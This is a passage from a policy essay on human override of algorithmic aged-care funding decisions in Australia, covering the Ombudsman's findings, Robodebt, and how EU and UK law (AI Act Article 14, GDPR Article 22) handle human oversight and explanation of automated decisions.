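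The department already has most of what it needs to supervise overrides. When an assessor uses the remaining override function, the software prompts them for a reason. The department monitors how often organisations use the function and raises unusual patterns through their contracts. It could do the same for changes to home support levels, with three additions: requiring a second assessor to agree, publishing each organisation's override rate, and re-examining a random sample. The department could also reserve a small part of the budget for upward changes. In the example above, a reserve of $20 million would pay for 2,500 people to move up one level, and assessors would know that each case used up some of it.

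Giving staff unlimited discretion to change results would be a mistake, because the evidence on whether overrides improve accuracy is mixed. But home care assessors have met the person, so it is reasonable to let them change results under supervision, and to withdraw that power if their changes in a sample of cases are no better than the algorithm's results.

### Would overrides favour people who argue best?

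A fair objection to restoring overrides is that staff would grant more of them to people who are confident or have persistent relatives. Beryl's neighbour has a daughter who is a nurse. The daughter brings a folder of hospital letters to the assessment and knows which words to use. Beryl tells the assessor she can't complain, so she might not get an override even if her needs were the same.

But the ban hasn't removed this advantage. A person who disagrees with a level has to ask for a review in writing within 28 days, and the neighbour's daughter will be much better at this than Beryl. To compare the two routes, suppose 1,000 people receive too low a level, and half of them have a relative who will press their case. In the first row, 20% of those with such a relative and 4% of those without ask for a review, and 60% of requests succeed. In the second row, assessors can override the result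 themselves, and they notice 50% of the mistakes for people with such a relative but only 30% for people without.

| Arrangement | Corrected, with a relative | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|
| Written reviews only | 60 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Assessors may override | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| The same, with a second check that catches 30% of the mistakes left among people without a relative | 250 of 500 | 255 of 500 |

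Under written reviews, people with a relative are five times as likely to succeed as people without one. They are less than twice as likely when assessors can override the result, but the gap in the number who succeed grows from 48 to 100. Whether overrides are fairer depends on whether one cares more about the gap or about how people without a relative do. It seems better for 150 of them to get the right level through overrides than 12 through written reviews, and a second check can close the gap.

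The fixed budget complicates this, because each increase may delay someone else's care. Letting assessors lower levels as well as raise them would help keep spending within the budget, but the reductions would tend to fall on people like Beryl, who won't object. Requiring a second signature on every reduction would give her some protection.

### From complaints to a finding against the department

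Political pressure built quickly after the launch. On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She was alluding to Robodebt, the automated scheme that wrongly pursued Australians for welfare debts. Eleven days later, crossbench members of parliament sent Rae a letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), asking for an urgent update and a timetable for dealing with the problems their constituents had raised. The Parliament of Australia lists 1 April as the date of the Senate inquiry's first public hearing.

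The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation the same month. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Others feared that the investigation would be too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported critics' view that investigating complaints about the system but not the system itself bordered on the absurd.

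The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 went further than those critics had expected. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how answers produced results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them.

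The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official was right that equations can be inspected, unlike some kinds of machine learning. But the official acknowledged in the same email that the Rules left out the equations in the third layer, so a family reading the Rules could not have worked out its own result. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

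The department responded by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The assessments strengthen its answer, since a formula revised with so much data may well have improved. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even with more data, the department can't tell whether the levels are right unless the data include some independent judgement of what each person needed.

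The investigation supports the criticism that the department gave people too little explanation and gave staff no way to act on an obvious mistake. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people received a wrong one, so it doesn't support a claim that the algorithm is usually wrong, or that it is wrong more often than the assessors would be.

A month later, the Senate committee recommended in an interim report that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their services (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). According to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee found that flawed scoring delays care, raises costs and pushes people into hospitals and care homes too early. Testimony to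 a committee can show that this happens, but not how often. In a submission to the committee, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care argues for a "preventive reset" of the programme. If early help keeps people out of care homes, giving them too low a level of support may not even save money.

Yesil adds that an override would not fix the algorithm. If the equations give too little weight to memory problems, assessors would have to notice and correct the same error thousands of times, and busy or timid ones would let it stand. An override is still useful while someone fixes the equations, and the reasons assessors record for overriding results would show where to start.

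### What has changed by December 2026

The government has taken several steps but has not restored the general power to override. In June 2026 it began a rapid review of the algorithm, according to SBS News. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the government's July concession over the tool did not satisfy critics. The Ombudsman then recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

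| Remedy | What it can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes an error in the assessment; a delegate must ask within 42 days | In the guidance since launch |
| Review | Lets the older person or a registered supporter contest the level; they must ask within 28 days | In the guidance since launch |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Sends unusual cases for a further review | Expected in January 2027 |
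| Bill to restore overrides | Would let a human depart from the algorithm's result | Not law |
| Independent review | Examines how the algorithms set levels and priorities | Report due in the first half of 2027 |

The bill comes from Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care. According to the petition by the partner of the person with a brain tumour, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, though a campaign petition is a weak source for parliamentary business. The bill had clearly not taken effect by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a result. The committee was still asking for such a power a month later.

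The correction procedure is for fixing mistakes in the assessment answers and does not let staff override the result. If Beryl's assessor ticked "no falls" by accident, a delegate can ask to have that fixed. But the delegate cannot use the procedure to raise her level when every answer is right, even if the level is too low.

The exceptional-circumstances route could help such people, but how well it works will depend on its design. If 5% of 200,000 assessments a year gave too low a level, 10,000 people would need it, and a route designed for 1,000 unusual cases would miss most of them. It would also matter whether the assessor can refer a case, because Beryl probably won't ask. Whoever decides will need legal authority to depart from the prescribed criteria, or the new route will fail for the same reason as the old ones. The government could probably give them that authority by amending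 the Rules, because the Act leaves the criteria for each level to the Rules.

The independent review could estimate the missing error rate by having two experienced assessors separately judge each person in a random sample. If the algorithm is wrong about 10% of the time, a sample of roughly 900 people would measure that rate to within two percentage points. Comparing the two assessors' judgments would also show how often experts disagree. If the algorithm differs from them no more than they differ from each other, it would be hard to call inaccurate. The reviewers should then report the error rate separately for each condition, because a low average could hide a high rate among people with dementia or motor neurone disease.

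## What does the law require?

Australian law stops Beryl's assessor from changing her funding level. European and British law is mostly meant to keep a person involved, through three kinds of rule. A duty of oversight requires the organisations that build and run an automated system to put a capable person in charge of it. A right not to be judged by a machine alone restricts decisions made without real human involvement. A right to explanation and review lets people find out why a decision went against them and have it reconsidered.

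| Rule | Who has to act first | What an older person gets | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of oversight | The maker and the service | Protection she needn't ask for, and may never hear about | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| Right not to be judged by a machine alone | The service, before it decides | A person who really takes the decision, unless an exception applies | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law |
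| Right to explanation and review | The older person, after the decision | Reasons and a second look | Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act, ordinary appeals |

### Article 14 and automation bias

The AI Act's oversight duty applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current wording of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a council that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

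These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they hardly address workload. The design of the system that Council B's nurse oversees could comply fully with Article 14 even though she looks after 600 homes. An inspector would have to argue that the council had failed to give her the necessary "support", and the Act doesn't define how much is enough.

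Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The Act names no other cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't see whether an agency expects staff to review 60 files a day or disciplines them for disagreeing with the result.

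Awareness may also help little, as the failed warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suggests. A provider could therefore comply with this part of Article 14 without reducing the number of wrong results that staff accept. Planted test cases would be better evidence of effective oversight, but Article 14 doesn't mention them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed the EU's training rule. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support staff's learning but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

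### Which care and benefit systems are high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions services that protect people in cases of "dependency or old age". The draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that local authorities use to distribute limited hours of home care. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim for care is also high-risk, as is software that sorts emergency calls by urgency.

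Other tools are exempt from the duties because the Commission considers their role minor. These include software that translates applications, summarises medical reports, or transcribes and summarises assessment interviews. For medical summaries, the Commission assumes that the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding, and for interviews, that the handler was present and can check the summary.

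This reasoning is weak. If a summary of Beryl's interview leaves out her second fall, a hurried case handler may not notice, and she could get too little help even though no software made the decision. So the exemptions rely on the kind of human checking that Article 14 is meant to support. They also cover some of the most common uses of AI in Swedish municipalities, such as taking notes.

The examples come from draft guidelines of May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

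The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When the oversight duties start |
|---|---|
| New AI that assesses eligibility for care or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk AI in medical devices and certain other products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Equivalent duties under the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
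| Older high-risk AI for public authorities, if its design hasn't changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters most for councils. If a supplier sells the first copy of a benefits system before December 2027, a council could buy another copy of the unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. An 84-year-old who applies for home care today might be 88 before Article 14 protects her. The delay gives authorities time to train overseers, but it also rewards suppliers for selling systems before the deadline and making few changes to them afterwards.

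### When has a machine decided alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to any software that processes personal data, whether or not it is AI. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains that people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Health data, which nearly every care assessment contains, gets extra protection. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for the ride-hailing company Uber.

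In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a public agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank refused her one. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

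The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation because it hadn't made the final decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made.

The ruling concerned a private loan, so it is less certain to apply to public care. But an official who approves every funding level a formula produces relies on it at least as heavily as the bank relied on SCHUFA. An assessor who visits the older person and often departs from the suggested level is probably in a different legal position. For cases between these two, national courts still have to decide when a score counts as a decision rather than advice.

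### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision made by software therefore still counts as solely automated if an official signs it without reading it.

The same Act made it easier to let software make decisions alone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a "prohibition with exceptions" to a "right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The service must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively.

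A pensioner in Britain who receives a wrong decision now depends more on her own ability to object. In the SCHUFA case, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 1,000 pensioners. If officials review the refusals before sending them and catch 40% of the errors, 400 people get the right answer. If the software decides alone and 5% of those refused ask for a review, 50 people ask, and if 60% of them succeed, 30 get the right answer. Review beforehand costs much more and can introduce new errors, so the British approach may be reasonable for simple decisions that software rarely gets wrong, but it suits people who are ill or confused much less well.

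The UK still sets stricter limits on decisions that use health data. A council generally needs explicit consent, or a contract or law that meets further conditions, before it can leave these decisions to software. These limits give more protection to an older woman who applies for help with washing than to one who applies for a benefit that depends only on her income.

The regulator's current guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft, published for consultation on 31 March. It covers when human involvement is meaningful and how to provide the safeguards. In a discussion of the ICO's work on recruitment, the legal directory Chambers explains that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An Australian delegate bound by the algorithm's level would not meet that standard. It would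 also be difficult to call the Cigna doctors' involvement meaningful, because they had the authority but hardly any time to use it.

An ICO (2026) impact assessment from May found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action. If the critics are right, an older person whose council refuses to reconsider a decision may get little help from the regulator.

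### What counts as an explanation?

An older person can contest a decision properly only if she knows what it was based on. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman after a phone company refused her a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be acceptable.

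For Beryl, that kind of explanation would be far more useful than the equations. The service could write to tell her that she scored 44, that level 5 starts at 48, and that the assessor recorded no memory problem, which would have added 5 points. Her neighbour could then say that Beryl keeps forgetting the stove, and both of them would know why it mattered. People would also learn from these letters which answers raise a score, so some might exaggerate. The service can reduce that risk by checking the disputed answer instead of withholding the explanation from everyone.

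Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with significant effects. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that class systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so the new right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Robodebt and the agency that would not check

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran without such protections from 2015 to 2019, mainly affecting people who had received working-age benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation would show him earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which he had truthfully reported no income. People then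 had to disprove the supposed debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The scheme was unlawful. It claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and the government later repaid or cancelled debts it had calculated this way. The mistake involved only division, and an official could have spotted it by comparing the payslips with the claim, but the government had removed much of that checking to save money.

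The royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. It also said that people should have a clear route to review, that agencies should explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

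A narrower change, already law, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must then list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make using personal information. Beryl could learn from such a policy that an algorithm sets funding levels, but not why it gave her level 4 or how to get level 5. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the aged care department had not complied with two of the commission's recommendations, which suggests that accepting them had not been enough.

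Even a good way to request a review fails if nobody is willing to examine the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a migrant, Mr D, who was legally entitled to stay in Australia while the government considered his claim for protection. One division of a tribunal had sent his claim back to the Department of Home Affairs for reconsideration. Another division then ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded the second ruling but not the reason for it, and in October 2023 an automated process unlawfully cancelled his visa.

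His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply again, then rejected two applications. It also told him that a decision could not be reviewed once made, and that he should stop making new complaints. His third application succeeded, but by then his family had gone more than two months without income. From the beginning, the department had held all the information it needed to find the error.

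Mr D wasn't an older service user, and we can't tell from one case how often agencies behave this way. But he needed three applications even with a lawyer, a document that proved his point and the persistence to keep writing. An 84-year-old with none of these would probably have given up sooner. The department agreed to all six recommendations, including a review of its safeguards for automated decisions. The Ombudsman also advised other agencies to check an automated result whenever there is a serious question about it. A law could require that check and set a deadline for it. For example, someone with the power to reverse the result could have five working days to compare it with the original documents.

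### Older people's rights at the United Nations

Data protection law focuses on decisions and the AI Act on products, but human rights law focuses on the person, so it could cover care in which nobody makes a formal decision. In 2017 the UN's independent expert on the rights of older people, Rosa Kornfeld-Matte, reported to the Human Rights Council on robots, AI and automation in their care. She recognized that such technology could help people live independently, but warned of risks to their dignity, privacy and informed consent, and wanted designers to consider human rights from the start. She raised the right questions, but her report doesn't bind any government.

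No global treaty deals specifically with the rights of older people. The UN disability convention protects many of them, but only those with a disability. A UN working group discussed the gap from 2011 to 2024 without drafting a treaty. In April 2025 the Human Rights Council created a new intergovernmental group to draft one. Governments would still have to agree on a text and ratify it, so a treaty is unlikely to help today's oldest service users.

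A convention could establish a right to refuse a robot and still receive care. Crowther and McGregor go further and call for work on "red lines", meaning uses of care technology that the law should ban. Their clearest examples are technologies that deprive older people of their liberty at home or reproduce the coercion of an institution. They don't think companion robots necessarily need to be banned, but they want public bodies to provide them only as part of wider efforts against isolation, never as a replacement for human contact.

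Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might apply to a companion robot that pressures a lonely man into buying things, but it would be much harder to apply to a well-meant device that keeps a woman indoors because her family worries about her.

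### First test: a formula that may not be AI

Suppose a council in the EU adopts the formula that put Beryl on level 4. The AI Act applies only if the formula is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A program that only adds points according to rules people wrote probably does not meet it.

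The boundary is unclear, though. The Digital Omnibus lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies, so a system can follow explicit rules and still be AI. Beryl's formula also contains weights estimated from past cases. This sounds more like inference, but separate Commission guidelines from 2025 place some uses of regression outside the definition. A supplier could plausibly argue either way, but has a financial reason to argue that the formula isn't AI.

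If the supplier wins that argument, Article 14 and the AI Act's right to an explanation don't apply. A machine-learning system that allocated the same hours of care would count as high-risk, even if it made fewer mistakes. Robodebt's division sum would probably have fallen outside these rules for the same reason. A law on public decisions would do better to base its duties on the harm an error can cause, because Beryl is left just as short of help whichever method set her level of care.

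Article 22 of the GDPR covers the formula whether or not it is AI. After the SCHUFA ruling, an official's routine signature probably wouldn't remove that protection. But national law can authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, and the same law can fix the criteria for each level. Beryl could then ask for a human reviewer, but the reviewer would be as bound by the criteria as an Australian delegate is. The British safeguards have the same weakness, because only care law can give a reviewer obtained under data protection law the power to grant her more care.

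### Second test: a robot that makes no formal decision

Elsa's walking aid keeps hold of her near the stairs after she says "let go". No one sends her a letter or changes her entitlement, so there may be no decision for Article 22 of the GDPR to cover. A lawyer could argue that holding someone against her will affects her as significantly as refusing her a loan. That argument has some force, but Elsa can't rely on it without a court ruling. If it fails, she probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR either, although she can still ask what data the aid stores about her.

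The AI Act doesn't list care robots among its high-risk uses, but a robot can still be high-risk as a product if an outside body must assess it before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. AI that only adds convenience doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The software that controls Elsa's support could therefore qualify, while a companion robot's conversation probably would not.

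The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that Article 14 covers directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which already governs emergency stops. This may work well, because the same engineers can deal with both the brakes and the AI. But medical devices stay under the AI Act, so two similar walking aids could fall under different laws depending on how their makers sell them. The woman's medication dispenser, which runs on a timer, is probably not AI.

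Even where the oversight duty applies, the deployer chooses who has control, and a care home would normally choose its staff. They protect Elsa, but Article 14 doesn't entitle her to her own means of stopping the system. If Henrik buys his lifting robot himself, nobody would have a duty to appoint an overseer for him, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

Elsa can complain to the home if the aid holds her for four minutes and bruises her, and safety, negligence or mental capacity law may help her. But if it holds her for 30 seconds every afternoon and leaves no mark, she may have no practical way to find out why or to have anyone reconsider it. A council that pays for her care could use its contract to require the home to record every hold, explain it to Elsa and someone she trusts, and have a named member of staff decide within a day whether to change the settings.
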